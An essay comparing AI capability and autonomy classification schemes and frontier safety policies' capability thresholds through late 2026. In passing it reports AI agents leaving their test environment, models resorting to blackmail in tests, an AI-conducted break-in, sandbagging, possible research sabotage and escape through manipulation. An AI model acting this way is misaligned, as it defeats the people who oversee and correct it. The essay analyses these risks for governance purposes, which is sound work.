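People can give the same AI model different amounts of freedom. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five arrangements. In the simplest, a program prints what the model writes. In the next, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has laid out. A model with tools also decides how to use them, and a multi-step agent decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

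Suppose a model is good at finding flaws in software. It could report them to a person, who decides what to do, or it could act on its own and break into a computer before anyone had reviewed its findings. Its ability is the same in both cases. Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face conclude that the risks grow as users give up control, and that nobody should build fully autonomous systems.

Calling a system an "agent" does not specify how much freedom it has. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of the term and note that OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise different properties. They divide the concept into five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intent over time.

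However, autonomy depends partly on ability. Few owners would put a weak model in charge of a company, because it would soon fail. A very capable model might take more autonomy than people gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they left their test environment. People can set an AI's autonomy only while their controls hold, so the objection is much weaker at the highest capability levels, where an AI can defeat those controls.

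### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind respond to the first two objections by separating performance (how well a system does a task) from generality (how many tasks it can do that well). They define each level of performance by comparison with people.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing tasks through an online marketplace |
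| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | The ChatGPT of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None in 2023 (artificial superintelligence) |

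From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system has to reach the cut-off on most non-physical tasks and have "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

Morris and colleagues deliberately leave open how many tasks count as "most", though they expect the share to be very high. The threshold can decide which level a system is assigned. For example, a system might perform at Expert level on 70 of 100 tasks, at Competent level on another 20 and at Emerging level on the last 10. If "most" means at least 60 per cent of tasks, the system is an Expert AGI. At 80 per cent it is only Competent, and at 95 per cent it is Emerging. The two-dimensional grid therefore still reduces an uneven system to one label, although Morris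 and colleagues recommend that developers also publish the mixture of levels.

They expect the dangers to change from level to level. Below Expert AGI, and for all narrow systems, most risk probably comes from what people do with AI, by accident or on purpose. Expert AGI would bring economic disruption and job losses but probably make fewer mistakes. Extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, would mostly appear at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. This sequence closely resembles Turchin and Denkenberger's, in which humans cause the narrow-AI catastrophes and the AI causes the later ones.

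Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale. People can successfully use a more capable system with more autonomy, but they may still choose to give it less.

| Autonomy | Who does what | Likely unlocked by | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Human does everything | Nothing needed | Those that already exist |
| 1: Tool | Human controls the task and automates small parts | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
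| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Expert narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads while a human guides or helps | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
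| 5: Agent | AI acts with full autonomy | Exceptional AGI, superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

The last row is out of date. It lists misalignment as a risk only for fully autonomous systems, which Morris and colleagues expected only with Exceptional AGI. Yet models resorted to blackmail in tests in 2025 and 2026, and an AI system carried out the whole break-in at Hugging Face. The dangers of autonomy can arrive early because people let systems act alone before those systems are good enough to be trusted to.

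### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

The physicist Aguirre argues that AI is most dangerous when it is highly autonomous, general, and intelligent (competent at cognitive tasks). Aguirre says that only humans currently combine these three properties, and that combining them would let AI replace people entirely instead of helping them.

A system with only one or two of the properties leaves people an important role. AlphaFold surpasses the best scientists at its task, but is narrow and does not act alone. A self-driving car acts alone and drives well, but it cannot run a bank. A chatbot may know a great deal about every subject, but if it only answers questions, it depends on its users to act. Aguirre therefore favours "tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it lacks at least one of the three properties and people can control it. Under his proposal, developers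 who combined all three at a high level would be strictly liable for any harm, while those who built more limited systems would have legal protection.

Aguirre does rank general systems by level. "Human-competitive" AI performs broadly like an average person, and "expert-competitive" AI performs most tasks like a human expert, with significant but limited autonomy. "Full AGI" matches or beats top experts at roughly everything without help. No human meets that standard, since it resembles a large team of the best people in every field. Superintelligence is the level above, and it outperforms even the combined expertise of humanity.

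The three properties explain loss of control better than they explain misuse. A narrow program that designs viruses might help a terrorist kill millions even if it has little autonomy or generality, because the terrorist supplies both. Aguirre accepts that tool AI would still need careful management but thinks societies can govern its risks as they do those of other powerful technologies. That may be too optimistic for biological weapons, where a single failure could do enormous harm.

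### Profiles instead of levels

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade an agent from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and do not combine the grades into an overall level. Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, to pursuing a single direct goal, to balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals without limit. Generality ranges from no ability, to playing a single game, to performing every human cognitive task.

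Efficacy measures how much an agent can change the world. It depends on how strongly the agent affects its surroundings and on whether those surroundings are a simulation, a "mediated" environment where people have to carry out the agent's suggestions, or the physical world. An agent that can only observe scores 0 in all three.

| Effect on surroundings | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
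| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The table gives the same score of 3 to a weak robot and to an AI with complete control of a computer game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the values as rough guidance to be adjusted for particular uses. A more serious problem is that the three environments do not fit cyberattacks well. An agent that breaks into a power company's network could cut off electricity to a city, but it is not in a simulation, needs no human to carry out its suggestions and handles no physical objects.

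They give profiles of four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

One system ranks above another only if its profile is at least as high on every dimension. By that rule, Claude ranks above both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and Waymo ranks above AlphaGo. The other three pairs cannot be ranked. Waymo, for example, has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. Ranking all four systems on one scale would require deciding how to weigh autonomy against generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open.

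Each dimension suggests a different precaution. Greater autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and greater efficacy calls for stricter safety requirements. Complex goals make it harder to check whether an agent is aligned, because people may be unable to judge its plans directly. A general agent can spread problems from one sector to another, so rules for a single industry may not be enough.

A profile describes a deployed system rather than the model inside it. If a developer gives a model tools, a longer memory or hundreds of millions of users, the system's profile changes even though the model stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly for each use. Accounting for deployment makes profiles more accurate than levels, but they take more work, and nobody can fully classify a model before knowing how people will use it.

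### A ladder with four phases

Another scheme divides a single scale of general ability into four phases. Below-human AI can do many things but performs worse than people on average. Human-level AI does a wide range of valuable work, though not necessarily all of it. Moderately superhuman AI does things that no known person could do, and superintelligent AI would win any struggle with humanity.

In the first phase, the main risks are bias, false information and help for fraudsters or weapon makers. Human-level AI threatens jobs, makes people dependent on it and lets its owners multiply their workforce in weeks. It may also begin to automate AI research. Moderately superhuman AI could escape control by manipulating people, exploiting security flaws and gathering resources, but humanity would still have a chance of stopping it. Humanity would have no chance against a superintelligence, so the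 only protection is to avoid a conflict, for example by solving alignment first.

Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme has a gap where a superhuman AI that has not taken power would fit, and the phase between human level and superintelligence partly fills it. This phase also gives a simple way to describe takeoff speed, since it is short in a fast takeoff.

The last boundary is hard to test because it depends on the outcome of a struggle that nobody can safely stage. It also shifts as the world's defences change, like Sotala's threshold for a major strategic advantage. "Human level" is a useful landmark for systems far below it, but for systems close to it, the term doesn't show which human abilities they have.

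### Placing a leading model of late 2026

The schemes differ most in how they classify current systems. A leading model of late 2026 proves open mathematical conjectures, writes much of its developer's code, and does part of the developer's AI research under human supervision. Yet it often guesses when it lacks a fact. It holds no independent power, and its developer can withdraw it.

A model that helps to build its successor but does not control the world is not mature in Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme. It is either narrow or young, depending on what counts as self-improvement. If helping to build a successor is enough, the model is a seed AI, the earliest kind of young AI, and the danger to watch for is a treacherous turn. If an AI has to direct its own improvement, the model is still narrow, and the main danger is what people do with it. The two classifications lead to very different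 practical advice for the same model.

Under Levels of AGI, the model's best mathematics is Superhuman and much of its programming is at least Expert. Its overall level depends on how strictly its guessing is judged. Morris and colleagues consider metacognition, including awareness of the limits of one's own knowledge, a prerequisite for generality. A strict judge could therefore refuse to call the model an Expert AGI, while a lenient one could call the guessing a minor exception. The model's autonomy ranges from Consultant, when it answers a user's question, to Expert, when it leads a research task. The corresponding dangers range from over-trust to mass job losses.

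Guessing is more dangerous in some fields than in others. Automatic checks often catch a wrong step in a proof or program, but somebody may act on a confident false answer about a drug dose or an approaching missile before it is checked.

By Aguirre's standard, the model is general and, in several fields, highly intelligent. It is roughly expert-competitive, and only its limited autonomy keeps it out of the most dangerous region. The risk is that its developer, or a customer who wants faster results, will remove the remaining human oversight.

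As a coding agent, the model might score 3 for autonomy, 3 for efficacy, 4 for goal complexity and 4 for generality on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales. That is only one step more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored in 2024, although the older model could not prove open conjectures. The profile measures how an agent acts and how widely, but hardly measures how good it is within a field. It does draw attention to oversight, because people may be unable to tell whether an agent's long, complicated plan serves the goal they gave the agent.

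On the four-phase ladder, the model ranks at human level overall, though its mathematics is already moderately superhuman and its factual reliability is sometimes below human level.

| Scheme | Place of the model | Danger it brings to the fore |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, young and mature AI | Narrow, or the first stage of young | Misuse, or a later treacherous turn |
| Levels of AGI | Competent or Expert AGI, with some Superhuman skills | Over-trust and job losses |
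| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | High on two, limited on autonomy | Removal of human oversight |
| Four-dimensional profile | 3, 3, 4, 4 as a coding agent | Plans that people cannot check |
| Four phases | Human-level, partly moderately superhuman | Concentrated power, automated AI research |

The model may pose all of these dangers at once, but a government that used only one scheme would probably concentrate on one or two. The multi-dimensional schemes do better because they show how uneven the model's abilities are and the choice about autonomy. None of them directly shows whether the model could help a terrorist make a virus. Finding that out requires a test of that particular ability.

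### The case for a single scale

A single scale can still be useful if abilities are closely enough related, and there is considerable evidence that they are. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, rank AI models. The median correlation between two tests' rankings was 0.73, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. It was 0.79 for tests of the same kind and 0.68 for tests of different kinds. If scores follow a bell curve, a model that beats another on one test will beat it on a test of a different kind about three times in four.

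Epoch AI bases its Capabilities Index on such results, and METR used an adapted version of the index to measure progress at Anthropic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how researchers can "stitch" tests together onto one scale and compare models that never took the same test. This helps because new tests replace old ones that have become too easy.

Another method is to find the weighted combination of scores that captures most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 language models on ten tests, though it notes that many tests measure much the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one study in which a single factor accounted for 66 per cent and another, of only 29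 models, that found three distinct but related abilities. In tests of human intelligence, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent, so by this measure the abilities of language models are at least as close to a single scale as those of people.

Part of this agreement arises because the models were released at different times. Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better, because both foot size and reading ability increase with age. Similarly, Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which makes the tests agree more than they would for models of the same age. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) removed the effect of release date from the scores of 19 models on five tests. The general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, so release date explains some of the agreement but far from all of it.

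Krakauer also suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four tests, its share was 92 per cent among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among those released after the first reasoning models. The second group has only four models, too few to confirm a change. Across all the models together, the share stayed above 90 per cent.

He finds another sign of specialisation in what remains of the scores after removing the general factor. In these remainders, models that did relatively well at school arithmetic tended to do relatively badly at advanced science, and the average correlation between tests was −0.24. That average is weak evidence, and the pattern of which tests go together is more informative. When five tests have nearly equal weight in the general factor, their remainders must almost cancel out, which alone produces an average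 correlation of about −0.25.

The reason abilities rise together matters more for safety than how closely they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance everywhere, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. In the deep world, a company that improved its model's mathematics might unintentionally make it better at designing pathogens too. In the contingent world, the company could leave that ability out, but a malicious developer could add it.

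Epoch AI found a second factor that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This pattern fits what Anthropic had chosen to work on, which slightly favours the contingent explanation. The evidence is thin because the second factor was barely larger than chance would produce.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by a simpler common measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began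 to solve open mathematical problems when it fell to about 0.76.

The same report gives a strong counterexample from Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same value, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from later training. Companies also measure perplexity on their own private code, so their figures are not comparable.

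Even a scale that ranks models correctly may not show how far apart they are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a test score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. The spacing on Epoch AI's index depends on modelling assumptions, as it does for IQ. This weakens claims about takeoff speed more than claims about which model is more capable. One can be fairly confident that a model at 150 is more capable than one at 130, but less confident that progress is twice as fast because the index is rising twice as fast.

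The single scale therefore works best for comparing models from different years or roughly estimating which risks are becoming possible. It works much worse for assessing a specific danger, such as whether a model can help build a biological weapon, where being wrong about one comparison in four is too often. It also doesn't show how much autonomy people will give a model, so safety policies need separate tests and thresholds for each dangerous ability, and information about how people use the model.

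## Capability thresholds in AI safety policies

AI companies base their safety rules on capability levels, with a separate level for each dangerous ability. A company names a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes what a model would need to be capable of to cause severe harm there. This description is called a capability threshold, and the company promises safeguards for any model that reaches it. A model can cross one threshold and remain far below another, so its developer does not have to decide how capable it is overall. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies, eight of which include conditions for halting development.

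Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, grouped safeguards into ascending "AI Safety Levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. By March 2025 Anthropic had concluded that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". For example, a model might need strong protection against bioterrorists long before it could automate research. Frameworks like Anthropic's have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

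### The frameworks in force in late 2026

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Framework | Domains | Levels | What crossing a level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | One threshold in each domain | Safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever others do, plus stronger ones that it recommends for the whole industry |
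| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | High: security controls, and in the first two domains safeguards against misuse. Critical: safeguards during development too, with no details yet |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | Critical Capability Levels, and Tracked Capability Levels in some domains | A plan to reduce the risk, and a decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

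Anthropic's two weapons thresholds describe what particular people could do with a model. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only 2023's AI, so the threshold does not rise as AI spreads.

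In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the company did not specify how it would respond to Critical capability. Google DeepMind applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels and a stricter security standard, but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability.

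The companies also disagree about which dangers their policies should cover. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz finds this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. That argument depends on Anthropic's high bar for catastrophe, for which the company gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation, while OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules for its models and investigations of misuse.

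The policies differ most in how firmly a threshold binds the company. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. This is a reasonable response to competition, but if every company adopted the same conditions, each could wait for the others to act. It also gives up the main attraction of a threshold, which is that everyone knows beforehand what will happen when a model crosses it.

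### From test to decision

A model reaches OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

In early August 2026, OpenAI spent several days testing Astra, an unreleased model. The tests showed significant advances in cybersecurity and in writing software as an agent. OpenAI also consulted experts, and on the evening of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

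OpenAI based its decision on being unable to rule out such attacks by Astra, not on proof that it could carry them out. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe. Anthropic adopted a similar rule in 2024, requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The rule errs towards caution because nobody can safely test a model by staging a real attack on a power grid. But two companies with the same test results could reach different decisions if one requires stronger evidence of safety.

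The public still got access to the model soon after the finding. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'*, published in October 2026, describes an engineer using GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter from 1809. The 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards, so outsiders had no published rule for checking whether the protections were sufficient.

### How takeoff speed enters

A threshold is useful only if the developer has time to prepare before a model crosses it. Anthropic's early policy therefore included a margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in "effective compute". This measure counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an illustration in Anthropic's current policy, a sixfold margin lasts almost ten months. At twice that rate of progress, effective compute grows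 81-fold a year (9 × 9), and the margin lasts less than five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it could not confidently predict how large the margin should be.

Reporting has a similar weakness. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If the pace of progress doubles, as much will change in the six months between reports as used to change in a year.

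The threshold for automated research directly concerns takeoff speed. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. This acceleration counts only if AI's own research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

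Even a fourfold speed-up of researchers' work might fall short of this. Redwood Research published an estimate that such a speed-up would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose new ideas become so scarce that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, and AI keeps it at the old rate. AI has then doubled the speed of progress compared with a world without it, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic revised the definition in July 2026 to make this clear. The revision makes sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady rate of progress is little sign of that. However, such a company would depend on AI for half its progress, so a misaligned model would have many opportunities to sabotage its research. The separate threshold for misaligned AI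 has to cover that danger.

OpenAI sets its highest threshold, Critical, at a more advanced level of capability. A model can reach Critical in self-improvement by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A model would therefore meet this criterion only after the acceleration had been under way for some time. OpenAI's other criterion, an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists, could give an earlier warning.

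### Anthropic's August report and November decision

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models as of 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which saw both versions, calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

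At 1.97 times the baseline rate, a year's progress falls eleven days short of the two years' worth that a doubling would produce, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. "Less than two" was therefore accurate as a central estimate but gave readers the wrong impression of how close the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. So the main disagreement was about what Anthropic had told the public. METR had also criticised the previous report, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for not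 adequately supporting its conclusion.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, which requires disclosing risks in a prospectus. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Three days later, METR published its measurement of a roughly doubled pace. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought the threshold already looked crossed. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

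A day earlier, in its documentation for a new model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Counting expectations makes sense because test scores show the effects of past research. A company that waited for a doubling to appear in the scores would act late, and the faster the takeoff, the later it would be. But expectations are much harder to check. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material METR could not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether Anthropic should have made the decision in July or should still be waiting.

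The practical consequences are also unclear. Under its own plan, Anthropic should pursue unusually ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It should also test its models' alignment systematically and become better than all the outsiders it pays at finding "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company completed a version of the jailbreak goal, limited to chemical and biological weapons, on 6 October. But a stronger requirement, external review of significantly redacted risk reports, applies when a report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only in expectation, it could argue that no such model exists yet.

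Its promise to delay when it is in the lead also covers a model it "will imminently develop", so expecting to develop such a model could be enough to trigger it. But the delay would require clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, and such evidence seems unlikely while OpenAI and Google release models of similar ability.

### What tests can miss

Every threshold depends on tests or judgements, and tests can underestimate a model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as "best-of-N", in which the tester keeps the best of many attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers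 call sandbagging. OpenAI is studying this possibility but does not have a threshold for it.

Tests also become less informative once models get nearly everything right, because they no longer show how far a model is above the passing score. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In February, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but found it increasingly difficult to rule out that the model had crossed it without assessments "more subjective than we would like".

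When test results are inconclusive, the company relies on its own judgement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve each risk report and the decisions based on it. Both work for a company that loses money if it delays a model. External review could correct for this, as long as reviewers can see the evidence and publish their disagreements.

A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic revised the definition of its research threshold in April and July 2026, and its threshold for novel weapons in May. Its explanations were sensible, and vague definitions have to change. But frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has become safer or the rule has become looser.

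### Who has access, and how well society is defended

A second objection is that risk depends on more than capability. Two companies might have equally capable models, one available only to approved laboratories and the other free for anyone to download. The downloadable model poses a much greater risk of bioterrorism, although both are on the same side of every capability threshold.

Anthropic's August report disclosed a gap in the classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests, that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher, because somebody was more likely to be able to get at the models' knowledge of biology, even though that knowledge had not changed.

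Defences outside the company matter just as much, as they do in Sotala's concept of a major strategic advantage. A threshold may suit a society where organisations patch software within hours and every DNA supplier screens its orders properly, but be too high for a badly defended one.

Companies partly accept that risk depends on more than capability. Anthropic calls its levels "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for misaligned AI depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access. Capability still has one practical advantage as a trigger, because a developer can measure it before release. Access can change overnight if somebody steals the model, and no company can measure how well every hospital and government is protected. Capability is a sensible basis for deciding when to examine a model closely, but the decision to release it must also take account of its users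 and the available defences. A company's thresholds also do not restrain rivals that ignore them.

### A common limit on AI ability

In late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies proposed rules for the whole industry, some of which again use a general scale of ability. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

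They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Jakub Pachocki recommends. A general limit could catch dangers that nobody had thought to list, which domain thresholds cannot do. Companies also wouldn't have to build a new test whenever models outgrew an old one. But no perplexity value naturally corresponds to human ability, so somebody would have to decide which value represents a given distance above it, and the answer could differ between mathematics and persuasion.

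Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. The two OpenAI models are an example, since they have almost equal perplexity but very different abilities. He also considered the measure easy to game. A developer could, for instance, choose training text that left a model worse at predicting the reference material but just as good at useful work.

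Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on perplexity would give companies an incentive to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The limit restricts only what a model learns from predicting text, so its abilities could continue to grow without changing the official measure. This shift would make models less safe if rewards for success also taught them to pursue goals their developers did not intend. A combined index of many tests would be harder to evade, but it would have the problems of weighting and spacing that affect every general scale. Luuk's argument for restricting what AI systems can reach, instead of how intelligent they are, applies to both measures.

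### A wait before the next generation

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, puts more weight on time in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but he wants to slow the stage at which AI builds its own successors. His outline for American legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced AI. Governments could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

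Such a wait would set a minimum for what Toby Ord calls the generation time. If every generation were much stronger than the last, a company could complete at most about six a year with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait, however fast its AI worked. By Ord's argument, this would rule out a singularity, though progress could still be very rapid.

The rule would also need a definition of "much stronger", which is the same problem a limit on ability has. A company could divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which triggered the wait. The wait's effect on safety would depend on what happened during it, as Gan's models of slower takeoff suggest. Sixty days of serious testing could reveal a hidden goal, but the wait would achieve little if the company spent it saving up ideas for the next training run. A rival outside the law's jurisdiction would not have to wait.

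Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and large companies can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. The leaders would also stay just as far ahead in time if every company had to wait equally long between generations.

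But the wait would restrict the companies with the strongest models first, and a small firm still catching up might never trigger it. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. Sacks's objection would be much stronger against a law that applied to every developer regardless of capability, or that let the leading companies choose the measure and grade themselves. Who benefits from the rules also doesn't settle whether AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need them.

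## Classifications by cause, pathway and severity

Capability thresholds are based on what a model could do, but the same abilities can serve very different ends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an experiment with an AI system that designed medicines. Researchers changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, without adding to its knowledge of chemistry, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons. Many researchers therefore classify AI risks by other features, such as who or what causes the harm, how events lead to it and how severe it is.

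### A test case: the automated economy

One scenario, in which humans gradually lose control over an automated economy, is enough to compare these classifications. This version comes from a story in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a paper on large-scale risks from AI.

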